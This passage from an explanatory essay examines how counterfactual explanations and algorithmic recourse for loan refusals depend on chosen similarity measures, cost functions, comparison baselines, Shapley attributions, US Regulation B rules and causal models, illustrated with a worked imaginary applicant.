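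Retaking the test would be the easier option only if gaining 0.1 of GPA were as hard as gaining more than 50 SAT points. The mistake has the same effect as making grades ten times harder to raise, yet the result still looks sensible because readers have no independent idea of what the answer should be. It does not damage the paper's main argument, which is that some students find tests easier and others find coursework easier, so one cost function cannot suit them all. The paper adds that percentiles favour the majority over minorities and outliers.

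### What philosophers made of similarity

The "closest possible world" that Wachter and colleagues wanted comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In Lewis's account, "if X had happened, Y would have happened" is true, roughly, when Y happens in the worlds with X that are most similar to ours. In 1975 Kit Fine raised a famous difficulty. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true. Yet a world in which Nixon pressed the button and a wire failed would be far more like ours than one in which civilisation ended. So if similarity means overall resemblance, Lewis's account makes the statement false.

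Lewis replied with an order of priorities for judging which worlds are most similar to ours (set out in Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021, *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*). The first is to avoid large, widespread violations of natural law, the second is to match our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, the third is to avoid small, local violations, and the last is to resemble our world approximately. A world where the wire fails needs an extra small violation and gains only approximate resemblance, because pressing the button still leaves traces, such as Nixon's memory of it. The world with the holocaust is therefore closer. Kasirzadeh and Smart present Nixon's button as a continuing difficulty for anyone ranking worlds by similarity, and ask how Lewis's priorities could apply to social facts.

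Lewis's criteria for similarity hardly help with a loan, because no law of nature makes a $20,000 raise a bigger departure from reality than two more years in a job. Lewis also used similarity for a different task. He took the "if" part as given and used similarity to settle what would have followed, whereas an explanation program starts from the approval and uses similarity to find the "if" part. If closeness is taken literally, the closest world in which the bank approves the loan might be one where its computer makes a tiny error just before the decision. The program never returns that answer because its designer has fixed the model and allowed only the applicant's file to vary.

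In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), Nelson Goodman argued that saying two things are similar means little until somebody specifies in what respect, and that the respects that matter change with the observer and the purpose. In his example, an onlooker at an airport may group luggage by shape and colour, but the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers about who owns it. A lender and an applicant can likewise disagree about how similar two files are without either being mistaken.

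Michael Morreau argued in *It Simply Does Not Add Up* (2010) that judging similarity in each respect separately and then combining the results runs into the same problem as combining votes. Three mixed plans for the imaginary applicant, each bringing the score to exactly 5, can illustrate this.

| Plan | Raise | More time in the job | Debt repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly repaying | None | 6 months | $15,000 |
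| Mostly waiting | $5,000 | 18 months | None |
| Mostly earning | $15,000 | None | $5,000 |

Mostly repaying changes income and time less than mostly waiting does. Mostly waiting changes income and debt less than mostly earning does. But mostly earning changes time and debt less than mostly repaying does. Each option therefore beats one of the others on two of the three features and loses to the other on two, so counting features doesn't show which is closest.

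Morreau's argument adapts a theorem about elections by the economist Kenneth Arrow, replacing voters with respects of similarity. When there are three or more worlds, no rule can turn every possible set of separate rankings, one for each respect, into an overall ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must follow the separate rankings when they all agree, it must compare any two worlds without regard to a third, and it must not let any single respect always decide.

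The theorem applies only to rankings, so a designer can escape it by also using amounts and declaring how many dollars count as the same size of change as a year. The nearest of the three plans is then mostly waiting with the factory town's MADs, at a distance of 0.875, and mostly earning with the city's, at about 0.91. Distance functions are therefore possible, but they need an exchange rate that the separate rankings do not contain.

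Kasirzadeh and Smart argue more broadly that similarity is inherently vague, that different orderings of worlds can make the same counterfactual true or false, and that any ordering reflects a particular perspective. The computer scientist Judea Pearl holds that people agree about similarity because they share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people see the social world from different positions and form different models of it. They want designers to state which similarity criteria they chose and whether those criteria are socially warranted.

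Their worry about truth applies mainly to statements about race and gender, which are their chief concern. The four statements about the loan applicant are all true of the model, so the vagueness affects only the claim that one of them describes the *closest* change. That claim is also the lender's reason for sending that statement rather than another.

### Fewer changes, or more ordinary people

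Many methods add other conditions to distance, such as sparsity, which means changing few features. A program can count the changed features, but this treats a raise of $20,000 the same as a raise of $2 million. Designers therefore usually combine the count with a distance or rely on the L1 formula to keep the count low. Wachter and colleagues used the L1 formula for this purpose on a model of diabetes risk. Two of their three published examples change only the level of insulin in the blood, and the third changes two measurements.

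The usual argument for sparsity is that people prefer explanations that cite fewer causes. This suggests that sparse explanations are easier to understand, but it doesn't show that one large change is easier to make than two small ones. A program that reports only single changes would omit the combination of a $10,000 raise and one more year in the job, even if an applicant could manage both.

Another condition is plausibility. A file can be close to the applicant's and still describe nobody who could exist, like the law student with a GPA of 4.4. Wachter and colleagues compare this with image recognition, where changes too small for people to notice can make a program mislabel a picture. They conclude that it is at least as important for the answer to describe a possible world as a close one. Karimi and colleagues sort the existing tests of plausibility into three kinds: whether each value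 is in its permitted range, whether the new file lies where the data are dense, and whether it resembles a typical example of the desired class.

Only the range test is close to a matter of fact. Suppose the city's data contain hardly anyone who earns $70,000 and lives in the penalised postcode. A density test would then count against a raise alone, and the program might recommend a raise together with a move, because people who earn that much and live elsewhere are common in the data. Better-paid people may be leaving the area, or lenders may have refused its residents for years and so have few records of them. A designer who relies on density treats past customers as a guide to what a future applicant can become. Without the test, however, the program may recommend some profiles that are impossible to reach.

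Ustun and colleagues criticise Wachter and colleagues' method for allowing only changes found in the training data. That method can't have had this restriction, because it returned a value of −0.65 for race. The criticism is sound for methods that do search only among existing records.

Perello, Valladares and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Steps to Success*, try to justify the choice with axioms. Their method directs a person towards approval in small steps that stay close to the region where real files lie, and they prove that it is the only method that satisfies a set of axioms they consider desirable. Such a proof is useful because people who disagree about methods can instead examine the axioms one at a time, though they may still reject them.

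### Asking people which change is smaller

For years, researchers tested their cost formulas mostly on simulated people. In 2022, *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* described evaluation on real users as "still missing" from the field.

One reason, according to the same paper, is that a realistic test needs people who feel that a machine has treated them unfairly in something that matters to them. In the human evaluation for *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), three undergraduate research assistants played hypothetical users whose preferences the researchers had assigned.

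In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) studied a situation closer to a real decision. They recruited 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan and asked them to imagine applying for one. Participants submitted details of their work, education and home, waited two weeks and then learned that an AI system had refused them. Each received five plans based on real profiles from a pool of 4,057 people. One plan changed as few features as possible, one had the smallest total distance, and three were random. On seven-point scales, participants rated whether each plan was a reasonable explanation of the refusal and whether they would carry it out.

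Distance had no detectable relationship with how reasonable people found the explanation. Willingness to act was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, and then levelled off. One participant would have changed their working hours "in a heartbeat", and another did not want to change various things just to get a loan. Some people rejected explanations because the changes were small. One participant, whose plan added two hours of teleworking a day, commented "Almost same" and gave it the lowest score. Another gave the highest score to a plan that involved rising from ordinary employee to company president.

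The first result is weaker evidence against distance than it looks. The experimenters refused everybody under a hidden rule about the size of the loan relative to income, and they left income out of the plans. Two hours of teleworking had nothing to do with the refusal, so the participant was right to doubt it. The ratings of willingness to act bear more directly on cost, and they give distance some support because it identifies the easiest plans, though it does not separate hard plans from very hard ones. *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection* (Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima, 2025), by two of the researchers and a colleague, proposes an alternative objective that accounts for how relevant each feature is to the decision.

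Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, compared plain distance with a weighted distance that gave each of five loan features a fixed weight for how hard the researchers thought it was to change. They showed 20 online workers 20 pairs of recommendations in which plain distance favoured one option and weighted distance favoured the other. Participants chose the option with the smaller plain distance in 63.81% of cases and the one with the smaller weighted distance in 36.29%.

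Choudhury and colleagues read the first figure as a sign that plain distance is inadequate. But the two measures conflicted on every pair, so the figure does not show how often plain distance agrees with people in general. The second figure is more striking because the researchers had thought about which changes were hard, yet predicted people's choices less accurately than chance would have.

The participants also disagreed with one another. One ranked a better credit score as the second-easiest of the five changes, and another ranked it as the hardest. One would rather move from a private employer to a government job than ask for a smaller loan. In a second study, with 41 participants, the researchers fitted a separate model to each person. Each model first rules out changes that the person finds unacceptable, then ranks the rest with weights learned from that person's choices. These models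 predicted 84.37% of preferences, a large gain over a single set of weights, but the applications were imaginary and people may misjudge what they would find hard in practice.

The weights came from a statistical method that Rawal and Lakkaraju had brought to recourse in *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020). Even experts find it hard to put a number on how difficult a change is, they argue, but can more easily say which of two features is harder to change. The method, known as the Bradley-Terry model, gives each feature i a cost βᵢ and sets the probability that people call feature i harder than feature j at

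e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

If three out of four experts say that income is harder to raise than time in the job, the two costs differ by log 3, or about 1.1. *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024) uses questions about complete recommendations instead of single features, so people face fewer odd comparisons. In simulations, the answers were enough to recover each feature's cost.

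But the comparisons determine only the differences between costs. Costs of 2.1 for income and 1 for time fit the experts' answers exactly as well as costs of 1.2 and 0.1. Suppose a program multiplies these costs by the distances from the city's data, 0.8 for the raise and 2 for the wait. The first pair gives 1.68 for the raise and 2 for the wait, so the raise has the lower total. The second pair gives 0.96 for the raise and 0.2 for the wait, so the wait has the lower total. Somebody still has to decide where zero lies on the cost scale, because the experts' answers don't determine it.

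In the newest comparison of cost functions, *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) tested whether popular functions meet minimal requirements for a meaningful distance. Methods based on the Bradley-Terry model did best, but only when large language models stood in for people and supplied many more comparisons. Using language models makes the method affordable for a lender with thousands of applicants, but the costs are once again a third party's estimate of what people find difficult, like the weights that participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study rejected in nearly two thirds of cases.

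## Compared with whom, and with which outcome?

Distance and cost functions compare the applicant with an altered version of their own file. US credit law has long also allowed lenders to compare the applicant with other people and report where the applicant falls short. Someone has to choose those people. They also have to choose which outcome to explain, because a lender with several interest rates can refuse the loan or refuse a lower rate.

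### The duty to give principal reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, marital status and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B. A lender that refuses a consumer's application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either state its specific reasons or explain how to request them. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the statement to indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. Reporting that the applicant missed the qualifying score isn't enough, so the imaginary lender may not write only "you scored 3 and needed 5".

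Congress wanted these notices to educate borrowers. Barocas and colleagues quote the Act's legislative history, which gives examples of what a rejected applicant might learn about, such as a recent change of employment or an over-extended financial situation. The notices can still be vague. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, says a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, and may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". It sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

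However, a lender must not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The interpretation gives the age of a car as an example. Designers of recourse methods can tactfully drop postcode from the action set, but a lender's notice has to name postcode if it was a principal reason. As Barocas and colleagues point out, neither the statutes nor the regulation defines a principal reason precisely, so the lender needs some way to rank the factors.

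### Two averages and two different reasons

The official interpretation, which dates from 1985, suggests two ways for lenders that use credit scores to identify the principal reasons for a decision. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and picks the factors with the largest shortfalls. One method uses the average for applicants whose total was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", and the other uses the average for all applicants.

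The table applies both methods to the imaginary applicant, with invented averages.

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average of those who barely passed | Applicant's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Applicant's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Years in the job | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Debt | −2 | −1.8 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Postcode | −2 | −0.2 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
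| Total | 3 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 | 6.7 |

The applicant falls furthest short on postcode when compared with people who barely passed, and on income when compared with all applicants. A longer notice would not remove the disagreement, because income comes first under the second method but can't appear under the first, since the applicant earns $5,000 more than the average person who barely got a loan. The nearest counterfactual with the factory town's data was different again, and was to wait two years.

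The first baseline compares the applicant with people who only just got a loan, which is the lowest standard that the lender accepts in practice. The second compares the applicant with everyone who applies, so the standard depends on who is in the pool. The average score in this pool is 9.7, nearly twice the pass mark, so this applicant's income looks poor by comparison.

Few people may score close to the pass mark, which would make their average unreliable, and somebody has to decide how far "slightly above" extends. The second baseline, the average of all applicants, needs no such decision, but it depends on who applies to the lender. Income remains the main reason only while the average applicant earns more than $67,000. If the lender opens a branch in a poorer town and average income becomes $60,000, with the other averages unchanged, the income shortfall drops to 1.0 and postcode becomes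 the main reason, even though the scoring rule and the applicant's file are the same.

Comparing applicants with an average can also hide a penalty that most of them share. People lose either two points or none for their postcode, so an average of −0.2 among those who barely passed means that one in ten of them live in the penalised area. If nine in ten of all applicants lived there, the average for all applicants would be −1.8 and the applicant's shortfall would be only 0.2. The second method would then almost never list postcode as a principal reason, although the penalty would still take two points from nearly everyone who applied.

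Lenders may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one. Since the two methods can disagree about the main reason, this gives lenders a lot of latitude. Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether firms use either method, and that neither compares the applicant with the decision boundary, whereas a counterfactual does. Both methods identify the applicant's worst deficiencies, which may be quite different from the near misses that the applicant could most easily correct.

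The choice of baseline is normative by the test of the two engineers, because two people who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about whether a lender should compare a borrower with the minimum or with other borrowers.

### Shapley values need a baseline too

Lenders with more complicated models often use feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the credit or blame for one output. Many of these methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output.

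The calculation starts from the file of a baseline person and replaces its values with the applicant's, one feature at a time, until the whole file is the applicant's. Each replacement changes the output by some amount. For most models that amount depends on which features have already changed, so the method averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

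Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, and S is the set of features that come before i in a given order. The term v(S) is the model's output for a file with the applicant's values for the features in S and the baseline's values for the rest, minus its output for the baseline.

With the imaginary scoring rule, the order makes no difference. Replacing an income of $45,000 with $50,000 adds half a point whatever the rest of the file contains. The Shapley value of each feature is therefore the applicant's points minus the baseline's points:

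φᵢ = pointsᵢ(applicant) − pointsᵢ(baseline)

The baseline can also be a group. Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that the Shapley values are then the average of the values against each member. Under the points rule, each feature's value is the applicant's points minus the group's average points, which is the shortfall in the table with its sign reversed. Against those who barely passed, the values are +0.5 for income, −0.5 for years in the job, −0.2 for debt and −1.8 for postcode. They add up to −2, the gap between the applicant's score and the group's average. The two methods from 1985 therefore compute Shapley values for two different baselines, at least for a lender that only adds up points.

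Shapley values have a reputation for objectivity because of a uniqueness theorem. For a given payoff function v, they are the only way to divide the payoff that satisfies four conditions: a player who contributes nothing gets nothing, players who contribute equally get equal amounts, the shares add up to the whole payoff, and the shares for two games added together are the sums of the shares for each. The baseline is part of v, so the theorem doesn't determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, survey the versions in use and conclude that their very different results make the uniqueness theorem "meaningless". They propose Baseline Shapley, which has its own uniqueness theorem, but the user must still supply the baseline.

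Merrick and Taly use a made-up moving company to show how far the versions can differ. The company's model recommends every man and no woman. In its data, 90% of applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. The task is to explain why the model recommended a man who lifts well.

| What fills in a missing feature | Share for being male | Share for lifting well |
|---|---|---|
| Values from the actual applicants | 0.10 | 0.00 |
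| All possible values, equally often | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Values from applicants who match the man on the known features | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the comparison is with the actual applicants, being male seems to matter little, because the average recommendation is already 0.9 and leaves only 0.1 to explain. The more men apply, the smaller this remainder gets, even though the model excludes every woman. The same happens with the postcode where nearly everybody lives.

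The last row follows the original definition of SHAP, a popular tool for computing Shapley values. It gives half the credit to lifting, which the model ignores, because knowing that an applicant lifts well reveals that he is a man. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in real data from 442 diabetes patients. They trained a linear model on ten measurements, of which it used only three, but this version of the Shapley value still gave nonzero shares to the other seven. If nobody else in the data shares any of a person's exact values, this version also gives every feature the same share, regardless of how the model uses it. Even the formula for the points rule can fail with this version, since the applicant's income carries information about their debt and postcode.

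### Looking for a neutral baseline

A designer who wants to avoid judging might give every possible value equal weight, as in the second row of the moving company's table. The result looks sensible there. Merrick and Taly also tried equal weighting on a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, using a well-educated person with a surprisingly low score. When they compared this person with the real population, having no capital gains lowered the score by only 0.03. When they treated every value as equally likely, it lowered the score by 0.79, more than all other features combined. Over 90% of people in the data have no capital gains, but equal weighting filled the comparison group with people who had them.

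Zero is another candidate. Integrated gradients, a method for models whose output changes smoothly, moves in a straight line from a baseline file to the applicant's and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average slope of the output in feature i along the line)

Here x is the applicant's file and x′ is the baseline. Because of the first factor, a feature equal to its baseline value always gets a share of zero. The points rule has a constant slope, so integrated gradients give the same answers as Shapley values. With a baseline of zero, meaning no income, no time in the job, no debt and a home outside the penalised area, the applicant gets +5 for income, +2 for years in the job, −2 for debt and −2 for postcode. With the average of all applicants as the baseline, income and years in the job instead count against the applicant, at −2.5 and −1.5. Using zero is also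 a choice, because it compares the applicant with somebody who has no income and whom the lender would refuse.

Recent work reports the same sensitivity to the baseline outside lending. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a case in which switching integrated gradients from a zero baseline to an average baseline changed the sign of the attribution for most features of the same input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that a variable may look important only because its value is far from the baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) states that a neutral reference point rarely exists for tabular data, such as loan files. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) finds that none of the usual baselines is more broadly applicable than the others, although it then looks for an optimal one.

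The matter is also hard to settle by testing. One common test replaces the features that a method ranks highest and checks how much the output changes. The tester has to choose a baseline to supply the replacement values, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice can change which method scores best.

Some of the variation is a technical problem of sampling. Software usually compares a person with a random sample instead of the whole group, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that different samples can produce different explanations for the same person and model. In Merrick and Taly's model of bicycle rentals, the 95% confidence interval for the contribution of the hour of the day ran from −36 to 15 rentals with 100 comparisons, and from 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set. *RelShap* (2026) reports that it hardly matters whether the comparison data come from the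 training set or the full dataset, as long as the two have similar distributions. That finding doesn't help decide whether to compare a person with all applicants or with those who barely passed, since those groups differ by design.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* offers the best defence of attribution methods. Each baseline corresponds to a different question, so the answers should differ. Users are at fault if they omit the baseline or present one answer as the only one. That defence works for researchers, who can read a methods section. But Regulation B doesn't require the lender to name the comparison group in the letter, and an applicant who reads only "income" can't know which question the lender answered.

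### Letting the applicant choose the comparison

Merrick and Taly argue that the person who receives the explanation should choose the comparison, instead of leaving it to the software's default settings. They tested this on loans from Lending Club, an online lender, using a model that estimates the risk of default. Their rule accepted the safest 15% of applications. One borrower it rejected had a high income and an estimated risk of 0.28. The average was 0.14 for all applicants and 0.05 for those accepted. The table shows how much each feature added to this borrower's estimated risk relative to each group.

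| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt relative to income | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The main reason is the same in both columns, so changing the baseline does not always change it. But three features that seem irrelevant in the first column together contribute 0.07 in the second, almost a third of the gap. Merrick and Taly consider the second comparison more appropriate because it leaves out other rejected applicants.

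Comparing a rejected applicant with accepted ones seems right for somebody who wants to know why others got a loan, but it sets a demanding standard, because many accepted borrowers were probably much safer than the lender required. Merrick and Taly's example from education suggests a narrower group. To explain why a piece of work got a B+, they would compare it with work that got an A−, the next grade up. The equivalent for a loan would be applicants who barely passed.

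An applicant who suspects unfair treatment might choose another comparison group: people with the same income, time in the job and debt as the imaginary applicant, but who live outside the penalised area. They score exactly 5 and get the loan. Compared with them, the applicant falls two points short entirely because of postcode. Under Regulation B, the lender chooses the comparison group and does not have to offer the comparison that would interest the applicant most.

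Averaging can mislead even when the comparison group is well chosen. Suppose half of those who barely passed earn $15,000 and half earn $75,000. Their income still averages 4.5 points, so the applicant's income still looks like a small strength. But compared with the richer half, the applicant is 2.5 points short on income, more than they could ever lose on postcode. This happened in the bicycle model, where the hour of the day had a tiny average share because its positive and negative effects cancelled out, but was the most important feature in over 60% of individual comparisons. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend grouping similar comparisons and reporting each group separately, though this again produces more reasons than fit in a short notice.

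### A loan at which interest rate?

A baseline also depends on what counts as success. Barocas and colleagues describe a careful borrower who will accept a loan only at a low interest rate. The lender explains only how a higher income would get them a loan at a high rate, and the borrower may not realise that the lender offers a lower one.

Earlier, a score of 6 earned the imaginary lender's lower rate, so an applicant could reach it by doing more of whatever got them to 5. But the nearest route to a loan may not lead to the lower rate. Suppose the lower rate requires a score of at least 5 and a debt of at most $10,000. If we use the factory town's MADs and rule out moving house, the nearest way to get any loan is still to wait two years, at a distance of 0.5. The nearest way to get the lower rate is to repay $10,000 and wait one year, at a distance of 1.5. An applicant who follows the first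 recommendation still owes $20,000 after two years, so they qualify only for the higher rate, and waiting longer won't change that. If the rates are 18% and 9%, they pay an extra $900 in interest to borrow $10,000 for a year.

Principal reasons change in the same way. If "passing" means getting the lower rate, everyone who barely passed owes $10,000 or less, and their points for debt average between −1 and 0. The applicant's shortfall on debt then grows from 0.2 to at least 1.

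Barocas and colleagues describe three ways a lender might pick the target. It could let the applicant choose the rate, decide what rate is right for them, which is somewhat paternalistic, or choose the rate that earns it the most. The advice to wait two years is accurate in every case, so the applicant can't work out the lender's motive from the letter. Of the difficulties Barocas and colleagues raise, this is the easiest to fix, because a lender can ask what rate the applicant is hoping for. It knows far less about how hard it would be for them to earn more.

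The target also matters for attribution, even with only one kind of loan, because a lender can explain either the applicant's score or the decision that follows from it. If the average of all applicants is treated as a single baseline person with a score of 9.7, explaining the score gives the familiar shortfalls. To explain the decision, the method counts how often each feature turns a yes into a no as the applicant's values replace the baseline's.

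| Feature | Share of the gap in score | Share of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 37% | 50% |
| Postcode | 25% | 17% |
| Years in the job | 22% | 17% |
| Debt | 15% | 17% |

The decision changes to a refusal once the file contains the applicant's income and any two of their other values. Income is therefore decisive in half of the 24 possible orders of adding the values, and each of the other features is decisive in a sixth. A lender explaining the score would give postcode as its second reason, but one explaining the decision could choose postcode, time in the job or debt, because the three are tied.

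Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, report larger disagreements of this kind. They explained the same models in terms of probability, log odds (a rescaled version of probability) and the final accept-or-reject decision. The most important feature and the sign of a feature's contribution could both change depending on which of the three they explained. Regulation B's two methods work with points, so they explain the applicant's score rather than the refusal.

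### Regulation B since 2025

The CFPB has changed much of its guidance on algorithmic lending in the past two years, but it has not changed lenders' duty to give principal reasons. It had issued two circulars on the subject. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with refusals that rest on complex algorithms. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the agency said that lenders using artificial intelligence may not tick reasons on its sample form if those reasons do not accurately or specifically identify why they refused someone.

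The agency withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed its explicit statements about algorithms, but the rule they interpreted remains. Reasons must still be specific and "relate to and accurately describe" the factors that the lender scored. A lender would still break the rule by ticking "income" when its model never considered income, but not by ticking it because it compared the applicant with all applicants.

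The second change concerns discrimination. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a final rule amending Regulation B. The rule took effect on July 21, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditing office. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three main changes: the rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, restricts special credit programmes run by for-profit lenders, and removes liability for disparate impact, meaning practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. The National Consumer Law Center traces the removed text to 1977 and argues that the CFPB has abandoned 50 years of consistent legal authority. The CFPB holds that the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers discrimination "on the basis of" race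 and other characteristics, not the effects of neutral practices.

This amendment leaves the two comparison methods unchanged but affects what an applicant can do with a reason. If most residents of the penalised postcode belong to one racial group, an applicant whose notice listed postcode as a reason could have argued under the old text that the penalty had an unlawful effect, whatever the lender intended. The new text counts a neutral criterion as discrimination only if it works as a proxy and someone designed or applied it with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic. The notice contains no evidence of intention, and a lender that compares the applicant with all applicants may list income first anyway.

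The amendment may not last, because the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations challenged all three changes in a federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Colorado, by contrast, will require banks from January 1, 2027 to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and to let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman (2026) in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. A full list of data needs no baseline, but the applicant has to guess which items mattered.

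## Does changing a feature correspond to something a person can do?

An applicant who learns that their income counted against them still has to work out what to do about it. Nobody can change their income directly. As Barocas and colleagues point out, a person can ask for a raise, work longer hours or find a better-paid job, and each of these affects the rest of their file differently.

The imaginary applicant scores 3 and needs 5. Earning $20,000 more would be enough if nothing else changed. The table shows what happens when they act on that, listing the points for income, years in the job, debt and postcode in that order.

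| What the applicant does | Score on reapplying |
|---|---|
| Gets a $20,000 raise in the current job straight away | 7 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 5 |
| Takes a new job that pays $20,000 more | 7 + 0 − 2 − 2 = 3 |
| Takes a new job that pays $40,000 more | 9 + 0 − 2 − 2 = 5 |
| Takes a new job that pays $20,000 more and stays two years | 7 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 5 |
| Stays in the current job for a year and gets a $10,000 raise | 6 + 3 − 2 − 2 = 5 |

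A new job paying $20,000 more would leave the applicant short of the decision boundary, because changing jobs resets their length of employment. An applicant who stays in the same job needs only half the stated raise, because the year spent waiting for it adds to their length of employment. Both outcomes follow the pattern in a figure by Barocas and colleagues that plots income against length of employment.

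The best feature to mention also depends on timing. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who could qualify with $5,000 more income or six more months in the job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, they may as well wait. If they need credit now and can start a better-paid job at once, income is more useful to mention. But someone whose letter mentions only income and debt may change jobs without knowing that this could hurt their chances. A lender that tries to keep its model secret by giving only one reason makes this mistake more likely.

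Even an action that changes only the feature in the letter can lower the applicant's score. The imaginary lender's score never falls as time in the job rises, but a model that learns from data may not be monotonic in this way. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more. Suppose the imaginary lender subtracts four points for anyone with at least five years. Waiting two years still brings the applicant's score to 5, but if they reapply a year late they score 5 + 5 − 4 − 2 − 2 = 2, which is worse than where they started. If the score instead dips before the target, a person who gets only partway there ends up worse off. A bare principal reason such as "length of employment" is even less helpful, because the applicant can't tell whether they have stayed too long or not long enough. This is one of the easier faults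 to fix, because a lender can prevent it by constraining the model to be monotonic during training.

### Searching for actions

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, propose that the program should search for actions instead of altered files. In their causal model, each feature equals a function of its causes plus a remainder for everything else about the person. An action, which they call an intervention, sets one or more features to new values, and the equations then determine what happens to the others. The program solves:

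minimise cost(A; x), subject to f(x_A) = approval and A being feasible

Here A is a set of actions and x_A is the person's file after those actions and all their consequences. In the version by Ustun and colleagues, the new file was x + a, so every feature the person did not act on stayed the same.

One of their examples has an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The bank lends if the salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000, and this applicant is at $200,000. The causal model has one equation of interest:

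balance = 0.3 × salary + remainder

The program finds the effect of a raise in three steps:

1. It works out the remainder from the actual file: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $2,500.
2. It sets the salary to a new value, such as $85,000.
3. It recomputes the balance with the same remainder: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

The total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so a $10,000 raise is enough. A method that ignored the equation would have required a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. By the paper's cost function, the $10,000 raise takes about half as much effort as saving an extra $5,000.

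That comparison of effort also depends on the data, because the cost function divides each change by the feature's range. An applicant whose parents could lend them $5,000 would be right to disagree with the comparison. The equation also contains a hidden assumption about time. Karimi and colleagues justify the equation by supposing that home-seekers save 30% of their salary. If they do so every year, this applicant saves $22,500 a year and will have $30,000 in the bank in under three months without a raise. The advice to earn more follows only if the balance stays at a level set by the salary.

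Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes shown in a nearest counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the feature values it describes only if the changed features do not affect any others. Otherwise, a person can make the recommended changes and still not get the promised result. For example, farmers might move a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield there, but the higher ground is colder, so the predicted yield may not change.

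They also prove that if the causal model is correct, the easiest intervention never takes more effort than a successful plan copied from a counterfactual. To measure the difference, they took four features from the German credit data and estimated the equations by linear regression. For a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual was to wait six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which, according to the equations, would also shorten the loan to 22 months. Across 50 refused people, copying the nearest counterfactual took 39% more effort on average under logistic regression and 65% more under a decision tree. These figures assume that the estimated equations are right.

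The imaginary applicant's new job is harder to fit into this scheme. A higher income does not itself reduce time in the job, since a raise from the same employer leaves that time unchanged. Changing employer causes both changes, but the lender's file has no feature for it. Karimi and colleagues mention this case, in which one action changes both income and length of employment, but leave it to later work. A designer who wants to handle it has to add something to the model that the lender never recorded.

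### Advice without the true equations

Wachter and colleagues used counterfactuals that "do not rely on knowledge of the causal structure of the world" (quoted by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera) so that a lender could produce them without a causal model. They thought accurate causal models might eventually help experts, such as doctors deciding how to move a patient out of an at-risk group.

Leaving out the causal model can be justified when the aim is to explain a decision. Karimi and colleagues note in their survey that an explanation requires only the relationship between the model's inputs and its output, while a recommendation also requires the causal relationships among the inputs. Advice that leaves out the causal model still relies on causal assumptions, usually worse ones than an explicit model would contain. It in effect assumes that features do not affect each other, or that a person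 can keep the rest of their life unchanged without difficulty.

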